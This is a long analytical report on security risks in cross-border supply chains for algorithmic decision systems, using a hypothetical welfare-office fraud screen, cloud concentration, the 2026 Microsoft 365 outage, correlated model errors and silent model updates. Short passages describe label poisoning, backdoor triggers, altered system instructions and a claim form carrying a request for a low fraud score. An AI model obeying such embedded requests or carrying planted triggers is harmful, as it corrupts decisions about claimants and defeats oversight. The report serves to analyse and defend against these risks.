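# Security risks of algorithmic decision-making systems built and run across legal borders

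## What these systems are made of and whose law applies to them

An algorithmic decision-making system is software that makes, recommends or materially shapes decisions about people or resources, together with the organisation that runs it. Welfare agencies use such systems to screen claims, banks to set credit limits, employers to sort job applicants, and border agencies to select travellers for closer checks. The definition includes the organisation because the same software has different effects depending on how an organisation uses it. One agency may treat a fraud score as a reason to investigate, while another may decide the case on the score alone.

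Most of these organisations buy, rent or borrow some of their data, models, code or computing from suppliers, many of them abroad, who keep changing what they supply. Each country's law covers only some of these organisations and suppliers, and only at some stages of their work. This creates a security problem as well as a legal one. Someone outside the country where the decisions take effect may be able to change a system's objective, alter some of its answers or turn it off, and that country's authorities may be unable to stop them or hold them accountable.

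### How much of the decision the software makes

Legal definitions of these systems are broad. *Governance of Automated Decision-Making and EU Law* (Hofmann and Pflücke, 2024) includes any software "supporting, or replacing" elements of human decision-making when authorities carry out EU law. This covers three arrangements. Under full automation, the software decides the case, and no official reviews it before the outcome takes effect. Under human review, the software proposes an outcome, and an official who can change it examines the case before it takes effect. Under decision support, an official makes the decision using a score, ranking or summary from the software.

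Countries draw the legal line at different points in this range. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* classifies both human review and decision support as partial automation, which the federal directive covers as well as full automation. The guide lists estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent as a covered use. A program that only applies a threshold from the regulations, such as a minimum age of 18, is not covered.

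The United Kingdom's special rules on automated decisions are narrower than the Canadian directive. They apply only to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as a refusal of benefits. A decision falls outside them if a person is meaningfully involved. According to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, that person must understand the system's logic and limits, weigh the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, nor is human involvement in designing the system. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* dates the rules to 5 February 2026 and describes a shift from a general prohibition with exceptions to a more permissive regime with safeguards. An office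 whose staff properly examined every case would fall under the Canadian directive but outside the British rules.

Fraud screening blurs these categories. Typically the software ranks claims, officers open the files at the top of the list, and the office pays the rest without anyone reading them. The same office therefore uses both human review and full automation, and anyone who can lower a claim's score can keep it from human review. Scale makes this worse. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* that a single human decision-maker affects a limited number of people, whereas an automated system applies one set of decision rules to everybody, so a small error in the data or the code can affect a large part of the population.

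### The layers and who supplies them

The oldest kind of decision software follows rules that people wrote down, such as refusing a claim if income exceeds a limit. Much current software instead derives its rule from past cases, which takes data, computing power and skill that few agencies have. The result is what *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls an algorithmic supply chain, a set of actors, linked by flows of data, whose components together produce the decision. A component is any part that comes from a separate source, such as a dataset, model, software library or cloud service, and a supplier is whoever makes or runs one. Suppliers are upstream if they are close to the making of components and downstream if they are close to the people the decisions affect.

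Outsiders are often involved in designing and operating algorithmic systems. In the survey that *Accountability Capture* (2025) reports, in-house staff had a part in designing 65% of the systems, contractors or consultants in 41%, and firms hired to build a custom system in 32%. Commercial multi-purpose products were involved in 30% and open-source work in 17%. Respondents could name more than one source. In-house staff operated the systems in 91% of responses and other businesses in 39%. Both sets of figures may understate dependence on outsiders, since a respondent could well describe as in-house a system that an agency's own staff wrote and run on a rented cloud.

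Building one of these systems starts with training data, such as past claims that have each been labelled fraudulent or honest. The model learns to reproduce the labels, including the mistakes. Specialist firms such as Scale AI and Mercor supply data and labelling. Cobbe and colleagues note that the big AI companies often leave this work to low-paid, insecure workers in the Global South, partly because exploiting differences between countries' laws gives them a commercial advantage. Placing an activity in a country because its rules are weaker or cheaper to meet is usually called regulatory arbitrage.

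The base model is a large general-purpose model that others adapt. Training one from scratch costs so much that few organisations do it; OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral are well-known examples. Fine-tuning is a smaller, additional round of training that adapts the base model to one task. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes it as joint production, in which the model company provides the model and computing power, and the client provides its own data and knowledge of the field. The adapted model then usually runs as an online service, so the clients the paper describes may not hold a copy of the model they paid for and helped train.

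An AI system relies on a large amount of ordinary software besides the model. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) traced the code behind 48 open-source projects with documented use in production. The projects declared 4,664 direct dependencies. Including indirect dependencies, the total was 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. The projects were chosen to represent a whole AI system, from data collection to daily use. A single agency would run less of this code, but even a tenth would be more than its staff could read.

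Hosting means the computers on which everything runs, usually in data centres owned by Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Organisations do not have to host their systems abroad, though. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) separates those who use infrastructure from those who host it, set it up and develop it, and gives the example of an organisation that acts as its own host with a self-contained machine on its premises. However, economies of scale favour using an outside host.

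Live data feeds supply current facts about each case, such as earnings from a tax authority, addresses from a register and identity checks from a commercial vendor. Cesarano and Monperrus treat every such source as a dependency whose format, content or availability may change without notice. If a vendor starts cleaning its data differently, no version number changes in the receiving system.

A language model also receives instructions, often called a system prompt, that tell it how to respond and are supplied before each case. The model company, the integrator (the firm that joins the parts into a product) and the agency may each add some. *Position is Power* (2025) observes that each organisation sees only its own contribution. This is an example of what Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon, the point in a supply chain beyond which an actor cannot see who is involved or what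 they do.

The last component is the user interface, a screen where an officer reads a score, a coloured flag or a summary. The integrator usually builds it. Filters may block or rewrite the model's output before it reaches that screen, so a test of the model alone can miss what the officer sees.

There is no complete record of who supplies whom. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), the largest attempt, used over 13,000 public documents to link about 9,700 organisations. It started from 36 developers of large models, and its coverage is densest around them. It leaves out private deals and is likely to miss links such as a local firm selling screening software to a welfare office.

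### A welfare office and its five suppliers

In a hypothetical case, a welfare office in country A uses a product from an integrator, also in A, to screen benefit claims for fraud. The product sends each claim to a model that a company in B runs. The integrator's software and the claim files sit in a cloud company's data centres in C. The integrator had the model fine-tuned on past claims labelled by a firm in D, and a volunteer in E maintains the free library that extracts text from scanned forms.

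| Supplier | What it supplies | What it can change without telling the office |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator, A | The product, its screens and its instructions to the model | The instructions, the score at which a claim gets a flag, the choice of model or cloud |
| Model company, B | The hosted model | The model behind an unchanged name, its own instructions and filters, its terms of service |
| Cloud company, C | Computing and storage | The underlying machines and system software, account rules, prices |
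| Labelling firm, D | Labels on past claims | The guidance for labellers, the people doing the work, its subcontractors |
| Volunteer, E | The text-extraction library | The code in the next release, who may publish releases, whether the library stays online |

These powers have limits. The integrator can keep a fixed copy of the library, in which case a change made in E reaches the system only when the integrator updates that copy. New labelling practices in D take effect only at the next round of training. The hosted model is harder to keep fixed, because the company in B controls the running copy. Some model companies sell access to dated versions, so Cesarano and Monperrus's claim that customers cannot select an earlier version is too strong as a general statement. But a dated version protects the customer only until the company retires it.

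Contracts may require notice, but usually only from each company to the next in the chain. The company in B would notify the integrator, which might not pass the news on. Smaller customers generally sign standard terms, and Cobbe and colleagues note that the supplier can change those terms or withdraw a service. Knowledge of risks also tends to stay where it arises, most likely because of commercial confidentiality, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026). Regulators do not expect to be told of every change either. The Government of Canada, for instance, does not count moving an older system unaltered to a cloud as a modification that brings it under the directive.

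If A belonged to the European Union, the EU AI Act would assign these parties legal roles. The Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The integrator would probably be the provider of the screening system, and the company in B the provider of the underlying model. The welfare office, which uses the system to decide about people, would be the deployer.

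### Making rules and enforcing them

Law is mostly territorial. A state's inspectors, courts and bailiffs work inside its borders, and most of what they can seize or close is there too. The power to make rules is separate from the power to enforce them, although the two usually go together within a single country.

States often make rules for conduct abroad, but they can usually enforce those rules only against people and assets within their reach. A's parliament could require anyone whose software scores A's residents to keep records and report changes, and this duty would formally apply to the model company in B. A can fine the welfare office, order the integrator to withdraw its product, freeze a bank account that the model company holds in A, or ban the company's service from A's market. It cannot send inspectors into an office in B unless B agrees.

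A has more control over some suppliers than others. Its control over the integrator is strong. The model company and the cloud company will probably comply if A is a market worth keeping. If A is small, they can leave, and banning their service would also stop the office's own screening. The labelling firm in D sells nothing in A. The volunteer in E has no contract with anyone and typically publishes under a licence that disclaims liability. Such work may take place in an unregulated development setting, meaning a place, stage or purpose of development to which no binding and enforceable duty applies. Even a country's domestic rules can exempt some stages. The Canadian directive, for example, excludes systems that departments use only for research and experimentation, although privacy and security requirements still apply to them.

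A could respond by making the integrator responsible for everything its suppliers do. That works as long as the integrator is solvent and can find out what happened, but it doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among several contributors. An accountability gap exists where nobody can in practice be made to explain a harm, repair it or pay for it.

The other four states also have enforcement powers over their own people and companies. B's government can order its company to stop serving customers in A. C's courts can order the cloud company to lock an account or hand over files. Neither would need A's consent, and the people whose claims depend on the system have no vote in either country.

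### Three ways to interfere with a system

In a goal change, someone makes the system pursue a goal its deployer did not intend. An employee in B might rewrite the hidden instructions so that the system ranks claims by how much money refusing them would save, while the office still believes they are ranked by likelihood of fraud.

Someone can alter the decision logic so that some or all inputs receive a different decision, while the stated goal stays the same. For example, a labeller in D might mark as honest every past claim that names a certain employer, and the model would then learn to treat such claims as honest. Hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in the claim form, is a backdoor. People can plant backdoors in ordinary code as well as in models.

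An external shutdown happens when someone other than the deployer disables the system or a component it needs to run. For example, if the cloud company closes the integrator's account, claims pile up unscreened.

The office can tell a goal change from altered logic by rerunning settled claims and looking at the pattern of wrong answers. After a goal change, the system competently pursues a different aim (here, saving money), and that aim explains how it ranks all the claims. After a logic change, the system still detects fraud well, but some inputs get a different answer from before. A system that scores at random shows neither pattern and has broken down.

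Some changes are hard to classify as changes to a system's logic or to its goal. Suppose the system begins to flag every claim from one province. If it still ranks all other claims by likely fraud, only its logic has changed, however large the province. If it now ranks claims everywhere by how close the claimant lives to that province, its goal has changed. A goal change should show up in an ordinary check of average accuracy, but a logic change that affects one employer in ten thousand may barely move the average.

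A shutdown can also spread, because if the company in B withdrew its model, every agency renting it would lose it at the same time. In supply chains, systemic risk means the chance that this kind of failure spreads through connected systems, and Cen and colleagues warn that chokepoints can amplify a local shock until it becomes system-wide. The EU AI Act instead uses the term for risks particular to the most capable general-purpose models.

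## How parts from many suppliers combine into system-wide failure

How far a failure spreads depends on who relies on whom. In the supply chains that Cobbe and colleagues describe, different actors handle production, deployment and use, and each can do its part only while the others do theirs. These actors need not share a purpose or even know of one another. The volunteer in E may never have heard of the welfare office in A, yet the office cannot read its scanned forms without the volunteer's library.

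### Core suppliers

Dependence in these chains is usually one-sided. The welfare office is only one of the many customers of the model company in B, but the office's fraud screening stops if the company stops serving it. Cobbe and colleagues call the actors on whom others particularly depend "core players". The signs they give include performing a function the application cannot do without, or sitting between two other companies so that every later step depends on it.

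The same company can also appear at several points in the chain. In the chain that Cobbe and colleagues draw as typical, one company hosts the application, hosts the AI service that the application calls, and supplies an AI service to another cloud company further along. A fault at that company can reach all three places. A deployer that checked only its own contracts would find just one of them, because the other two lie beyond its accountability horizon.

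Large suppliers take up several positions because they are integrated both horizontally and vertically. They integrate horizontally by selling in many markets, so that one company offers storage, databases, login management, maps, office software and AI models. They integrate vertically by owning successive stages of production and distribution, from the data centre to the model trained there and the interface customers use to reach it. These companies make it easy to combine their services, and may charge less to customers who do.

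Most AI companies specialise in something such as recruitment or legal documents and rent their computing infrastructure from a larger company, so an agency that picks a small specialist may still depend on a large supplier. Cobbe and colleagues mention exam-monitoring software for universities that repackages Amazon's facial recognition. They also describe customers who reach a specialist's model through one cloud company while the specialist uses another for its own infrastructure. These customers may lose service if either cloud company fails.

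### How concentrated the market is

In 2023 Cobbe and colleagues wrote that these chains were increasingly consolidating around Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The latest market figures show a concentrated market, but not one that is becoming more concentrated. According to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), which reports data from the market analysts Synergy Research Group, worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was $167.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon took 26% of it, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, a combined 61%. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) gives the changes over the year: Amazon lost three points, Microsoft lost one and Google gained three. Their combined share therefore barely moved from about 62% a year earlier, although the market grew by 55% and their combined revenue by about half.

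*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, reached Synergy's top ten for the first time, with revenue shares of 2% and 3%. Their arrival does not show that customers depend on a wider range of infrastructure, because revenue is counted by who sells a service, regardless of whose machines run it. If an AI company resells capacity that it rents from Amazon, its own share rises, but a fault at Amazon still reaches its customers.

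A company's worldwide market share is also a poor measure of how much any one country depends on it. If a country's tax, welfare and police agencies all rent from the same company, a failure at that company stops all of them, even if it has only 5% of the world market.

### Why parts that pass their tests can fail together

Each supplier tests its component against the uses and dangers it has in mind. The volunteer in E checks that the library reads common scan formats and survives a damaged file. The model company checks whether its model gives abusive or dangerous answers, and the cloud company checks whether strangers can get into a customer's account. If a claimant's form contains a request that the model give a low fraud score, the library extracts the request correctly, the cloud stores it securely, and the model receives it with the rest of the case. The score may then be wrong even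 though each component did what its supplier tested.

Cobbe and colleagues describe this in terms of threat models, the sets of attackers and attacks that tests assume. Suppliers whose tests assume different threat models cannot simply combine their results.

They also warn that statistical guarantees may not hold once systems are combined. Suppose, for example, that the library reads 99% of characters correctly. If its errors are independent, it reads a ten-digit reference number correctly about 90% of the time (0.99^10). Suppose also that the model wrongly flags 3% of honest claims when its inputs are correct. Even if both figures are accurate, about one claim in ten now reaches the model with a wrong number, which doesn't match the tax authority's records. If such a mismatch raises an honest claimant's chance of a flag to 30%, the overall rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 30%, or 5.7%, nearly double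 what the model company measured. Nobody could have calculated this rate from the two suppliers' test reports, because the 30% arises only when the library and the model are used together.

An officer who sees the mismatch may reject the claim as fraudulent, and the rejected claim may be added to the data for the next round of training. The model would then learn to treat a misread number as a sign of fraud. A reading error in a free library would thus become part of the decision rule, and checking the new model against the office's past decisions would not reveal the error, because the two would agree.

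Errors like these are also hard to trace. According to Cobbe and colleagues, customers may not know of a fault until they notice odd behaviour, and may then struggle to find where in the chain it arose. An office that sees a jump in flags for one town might suspect the library, the model, the tax feed, or actual fraud in that town.

In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) concludes from this kind of interaction that a model regulators class as low-risk on its own may produce high-risk outcomes inside a larger decision pipeline. His working paper argues this without measuring it, and he goes too far in claiming that no refinement of risk assessment can solve the problem. In the example above, running scanned forms with known answers through the whole chain would reveal the extra flags. But such a test could not rule out failures on inputs nobody thought to include, or in a chain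 whose members change from one run to the next.

### Two calculations

Suppose a system has twelve components, and each has a 1% chance per year that someone compromises it, independently of the others. The chance that all twelve get through the year is 0.99^12, or about 88.6%. The chance that at least one does not is

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11%.

Each supplier can truthfully describe its own risk as one in a hundred, while the office faces about one in nine. Even tiny risks add up when a system has more components. If a system had 10,000 software packages, slightly fewer than Cesarano and Monperrus counted, and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of at least one compromise that year would be just under 10%.

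The formula assumes that the components fail independently. If they don't, the chance of at least one compromise in a year can be anywhere from 1%, if all twelve always fail together, to 12%, if no two ever fail in the same year. Buying all twelve from one company could therefore lower an office's chance of suffering any compromise. The formula also counts compromises that will never affect a decision.

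The second calculation compares two countries with a thousand welfare offices each. In one country each office has its own supplier, and in the other all of them share one. Every supplier has a 1% chance of failing in a given year.

| | A thousand separate suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of offices that fail per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that no office fails | about 0.004% | 99% |
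| What happens in practice | 4 to 16 offices fail in about 96% of years | none fail, or all do |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | practically zero | 1% |

The expected losses are equal, but the country can respond better when only some offices fail. When ten offices go down, the other 990 can lend staff and take over urgent claims, which is impossible when all thousand go down.

No single office has much reason to care about this, because its own risk is 1% under either arrangement and a supplier of its own would probably cost more. The danger is visible only to someone who looks at all the offices together, which is usually nobody's job if they belong to different agencies or countries.

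*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) would class the second country's problem as a single-model systemic risk, in which one widely used model or platform fails for everyone who relies on it. The paper criticises the EU AI Act for tying systemic risk to the most capable models. The calculation supports this criticism because it doesn't depend on how capable the shared component is.

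### One company's fault in more than seventy countries

The failure of Microsoft 365 in November 2026 shows how a fault in an ordinary component can spread. Microsoft 365 combines email, calendars, documents and online meetings, and users connect to it through gateway servers. In July 2026 Microsoft changed the software on those servers to fix an earlier problem, and the change ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) quotes the company's preliminary explanation that its tests missed the defect because it had run them on older, weaker machines, which were less prone to it.

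On 12 November, North America reached its daily peak while about 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service. The gateway served email and was also carrying traffic from Teams, the meetings and chat service, which an automatic safety measure had moved there some fifteen hours before the outage. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), this combination was normally within operating limits and would have caused no disruption without the hidden defect, which made servers stall. Microsoft's traffic management moved users from the stalled servers to the working ones, which then stalled as well. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers had stopped responding.

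This was a composition failure inside a single company. A resilient system should move traffic away from a broken server, but here doing so spread the overload. Barriers between regions should have contained the damage. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* notes that they failed because of what Microsoft called a separate issue, which its executive Charles Lamanna did not describe. Recovery was also slow, because waiting traffic overloaded restored servers and the usual rollback tools could not quickly reverse a months-old change.

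*Microsoft Outage Explained* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reports that email was down worldwide for 23 hours and 50 minutes. *Microsoft outage exposes global reliance on core tech providers* (Irish Times, 2026) describes effects in more than 70 countries. Some staff of the English health service went back to paper records, some British police forces had trouble with online crime reports, and a sheriff's office in Colorado asked people to pay bail in cash. IBTimes Australia says the outage also affected court systems in Singapore and the service that Japanese government employees use for daily work. The fault also spread to AI products, with OpenAI and Anthropic both reporting errors in the connectors that link their systems to Microsoft 365, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*.

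The outage is indirect evidence about decision systems, because the reported effects fell mostly on email, records and payments rather than on software that scores people. Still, an office that receives evidence and appeals by email cannot decide cases properly without it. Microsoft ruled out an attack, so the case shows how far the effects of an accident can spread, but it does not show whether an intruder could have caused the same effects on purpose.

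Market share is a limited measure of exposure. Synergy's cloud figures, for example, cover infrastructure but leave out finished products such as Microsoft 365. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update and withdrew it within 78 minutes. By then it had affected at least 8.5 million Windows devices, which Microsoft put at less than 1% of all Windows machines. About 10,000 flights were still cancelled, because airlines could not operate without some of the affected machines.

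A local fault can disrupt services in other countries. *The Outage Flu of 2026* (CityNews, 2026) reports that on 20 October 2026 a power problem at one Google data centre in London disrupted 38 services. The outage affected British court video systems, and customers of the payments company Revolut had trouble with card payments and transfers across Europe. Customers in other countries probably did not know that their payments depended on power at a London data centre.

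### Different suppliers, similar mistakes

Buying from several suppliers protects against simultaneous failure only to the extent that their products fail independently, and there is now a good deal of evidence that language models from different suppliers do not.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from Hugging Face's public leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, the average was 60%, compared with the third expected from random guessing. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with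 about 13% expected by chance.

Models from the same company agreed more, as did models built on the same architecture, as one would expect when components are shared. But accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. An agency that replaces two mediocre models with two good ones from different companies may therefore get fewer errors overall, but a larger share of the remaining errors may be common to both models.

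In the HELM data, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A common origin would explain the match but is unproven. A buyer who used one model to check the other would have gained almost nothing.

Models agree partly because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models, so random guessing is a weak baseline. Kim and colleagues concede that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Forecasting allows a better comparison because researchers have measured how much people's errors correlate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the errors rise and fall in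 exact proportion. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. That range comes from earlier research on different questions, so the gap is approximate, but it is very wide. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training left the models' correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

An office that wants a second model as a check needs to know how often the second model is wrong when the first one is, as well as how often their wrong answers match. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring this by taking the cases in which at least one of two models errs and counting the share in which both give the same wrong answer. Suppose two models each make 100 errors, 80 of them on the same questions, and give the same wrong answer on 60 of those. At least one model errs on 120 questions,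 so the measure is 60/120, or 50%. An officer comparing the models' answers would see a difference on only the other 60 questions.

Agencies might well want to check one model's legal answers against those of others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one of the fifteen had the right answer 98.4% of the time. Giving weak models the same vote as strong ones must explain some of the shortfall, but it cannot explain all of it, because fifteen independent voters who were each right 80% of the time would produce a correct majority on more than 99% of questions.

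Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors could affect job applicants, using 20 models to rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. In one simulation, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.75^20 of applicants, about 0.3%, would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so 20% is an upper limit on the share unfairly excluded.

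However, in the same study's simulated market, where each firm could hire one person, firms did best when they used the latest models, which were the most accurate but also more correlated than a random selection. Applicants who got a job were also more likely to get one they wanted when all firms used the same model, because the few who were favoured had several offers to choose from. Accuracy can therefore matter more than variety in hiring. I doubt that this applies to welfare, because a claimant whom one office wrongly refuses usually cannot accept a better offer from another. Claimants would face the shared mistake without gaining more choice.

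### Whether large suppliers are worth the risk

The table of a thousand offices assumed that large and small suppliers fail equally often, which defenders of large suppliers could reasonably dispute. A company with thousands of customers can pay for an overnight security team and fix a vulnerability once for all of them. A welfare office that runs its own server may wait weeks for its only technician to install the same fix. If small suppliers failed in 5% of years and the large one in 1%, sharing the large one would cut the average number of failed offices per year from 50 to 10.

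Whether a large shared supplier's lower failure rate makes it the better choice depends on how harm grows with the number of offices that fail together. If harm is proportional to that number, the shared supplier is better whenever its failure rate is lower. Suppose instead that harm grows with the square of the number, because neighbouring offices can no longer help. If a thousand offices use separate suppliers that each fail independently 1% of the time, the average square is about 110. With one shared supplier, it is the failure rate times a million. The two are equal at a failure rate of 0.011%, so the shared supplier would have to be about 90 times as reliable as the small ones. The square is only an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured the real curve for public services. But the result depends so heavily on this assumption that better security alone doesn't show that the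 shared supplier is the better choice.

Keeping a second supplier on standby often prevents outages. If two independent suppliers are each unavailable 1% of the time, both are unavailable at the same time only 0.01% of the time. But the standby also needs access to the claim files, which gives intruders another way to read or alter them. In the first calculation, adding a thirteenth component raises the chance of at least one compromise from 11.4% to 12.2%.

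A fair comparison of large and small suppliers requires failure rates for both, per customer and per year, using the same definition of failure. The existing counts do not provide this. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites a tracker that lists 62 major outages at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare since January 2020, 18 of them between January and 10 November 2026. The previous six years averaged about seven a year, so 2026 was much worse. But the services have also grown quickly, and the tracker counts incidents rather than affected customers and includes no small hosts. Most outages have accidental causes, so judging whether large suppliers are better at keeping intruders out would require figures on break-ins.

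Evidence on whether suppliers can contain failures would also help. In Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026), the security consultant Rayad Kamal Ayub points out that restarting a machine does not prove it can carry normal demand. A supplier could run drills that cut off a whole region at peak load, on its current hardware, and publish whether the other regions kept working. If these drills regularly succeeded, the case for sharing a supplier would be much stronger, because the "none or all" in the table would become "none or a few".

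An office could test models itself by running several thousand settled claims, including some that officers first decided wrongly, through two suppliers' models and counting how many of the first model's mistakes the second catches. If the second catches most of them, paying for both gives real protection. If it catches few, the office should probably buy the more accurate model and spend the rest of the money on people who read files.

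## How systems change after they have been checked

Running settled claims through the whole chain shows how the welfare office's system behaves on the day of the test. The result is valid only until the system or the claims change, which can happen in several ways.

| Change | Who decides | Who hears of it | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company in B replaces or retunes the hosted model | The company in B | Sometimes its direct customers, seldom the office | Release notes, if any, and different answers to the same question |
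| The system learns from new cases | Whoever schedules the retraining | The office, if its contract says so | A new model, and the new cases if someone keeps them |
| The claims change | Nobody | Nobody | A shift in the statistics on claims and outcomes |
| Someone edits the instructions or reference documents | Staff at the model company, the integrator or the office | Often nobody outside the organisation that made the edit | An edit history, if the software keeps one |
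| An agent picks other tools or services | The agent, within limits the integrator sets | Nobody in advance | A log of that run, if the integrator keeps one |

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as one that changes what users experience and that the supplier does not publicly tie to a named version and a date. The model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, may stay the same, but a new filter or a rule that sends some requests to a cheaper model can change the office's results as much as new weights would. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Eight published release notes, but these covered launches and prices far more reliably than changes to models already in service, and only two companies marked the changes that mattered for safety.

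A learning system changes when someone trains it on new cases. The integrator might retrain the fraud model every quarter on the office's latest decisions, and it can keep the old model for comparison. The company in B may also be learning from the same claims, as Cobbe and colleagues note that large suppliers can refine their models on customers' input data. In that case, the office has no old copy to compare with the new model.

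The claims themselves can change without anyone deciding to change them, which is usually called drift. Suppose the model catches 80% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 4% of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, it flags 320 fraudulent and 480 honest claims, so an officer finds fraud in two flagged files out of five. If the fraud rate then falls to 1%, the same model flags 80 fraudulent and 495 honest claims, and the officer finds fraud in about one file in seven. Both error rates are still exactly what the auditors measured. In practice they would probably change too, for example after a redesign of the claim form.

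Instructions are the quickest part to change, because an employee can rewrite a paragraph in minutes without training anything. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on altered instructions on the social network X, two blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. New reference documents can also change some of a system's answers without any change to the model, as when the ministry uploads a new edition of the benefits manual that the model uses.

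An agent is a system, now usually built on a language model, that chooses its own next steps, including which outside tools to call. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a supply chain formed this way can differ each time it runs, so the full list of participants may be known only afterwards. Two claims on the same morning could pass through different companies in different countries. Testing every route soon takes a lot of work. An agent that picks one of four identity checkers, one of three translation services and one of five document searches has 60 possible combinations, and a fifth identity checker adds 15 more.

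### Measured changes behind an unchanged name

In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found large differences between the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT. Their study shows how much a model can change in three months. But the versions were explicitly different, as Chauvin and colleagues point out, so the study does not show that models change without notice.

Chauvin and colleagues looked for unannounced changes in hosted models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 models at ten companies and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the first piece of its reply. Because these probabilities vary from one request to the next, the researchers compared whole days and counted only shifts far outside a model's usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per hosted model per year. The rate was 2.2 a year at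 the hosting company Fireworks and zero across OpenAI's 19 models. All but three affected models whose weights anyone can download, where customers might expect the most stability.

The researchers asked four companies about suspected changes. Two did not reply and two would not give details, although one of these, Nebius, said that it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new server software. Because it counts harmless changes the same as damaging ones and misses small changes, 0.86 could overestimate or underestimate the changes that matter.

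For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 decisions by US presidents and 15 imaginary reforms, twice a day for the 30 days ending on 12 October 2026. Three times, the service changed while the model's name stayed the same. On five days in September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral. Scores of zero, normally at most 2.5% of its answers, rose to 8% in one setting and 14% in another, and its stated confidence dropped by about half a point out of five. The episode ended on the day Anthropic released the next version. Anthropic's published instructions for the model had not changed, and Vasilyev does not know the cause.

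Mistral permanently moved his account to a new product, which appeared on screen mainly as a renamed option. From that day the chatbot's comments were three to four times as long, its scores were milder, and its confidence was about one point lower. Mistral had announced the move in its release notes but did not say which model the new product used.

Vasilyev worked alone and used the public chat pages rather than the paid connection an integrator would use. His questions have no correct answers, so it is impossible to tell whether the judgments got worse. Most judgments kept the same sign. For every chatbot except Mistral, scores taken 25 days apart differed by about half a point on a scale from −5 to +5, which is less than the usual gap between two companies' chatbots on the same day. But even a small shift can matter in a fraud screen with a fixed cut-off, because it can change the outcome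 for every claim near the cut-off.

### An audit that takes longer than the update

Suppose an audit takes ten weeks and the company in B updates its model every six weeks. The auditors start on the day version 1 goes live and begin the next audit as soon as they finish one.

| Week | Version in use | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | First audit starts, on version 1 |
| 6 | 2 | |
| 10 | 2 | Report on version 1; second audit starts, on version 2 |
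| 12 | 3 | |
| 18 | 4 | |
| 20 | 4 | Report on version 2 |

The office never has a report on the version it is using. Starting the audit on a different day does not help, since the next update is never more than six weeks away. If the auditors instead test whatever is live, their report mixes results from two or three versions. If updates were more than ten weeks apart and auditors started at every release, the office would have a current report for only (U − 10)/U of the time, where U is the number of weeks between updates. To have a current report at least half the time, it would need updates at least twenty weeks apart.

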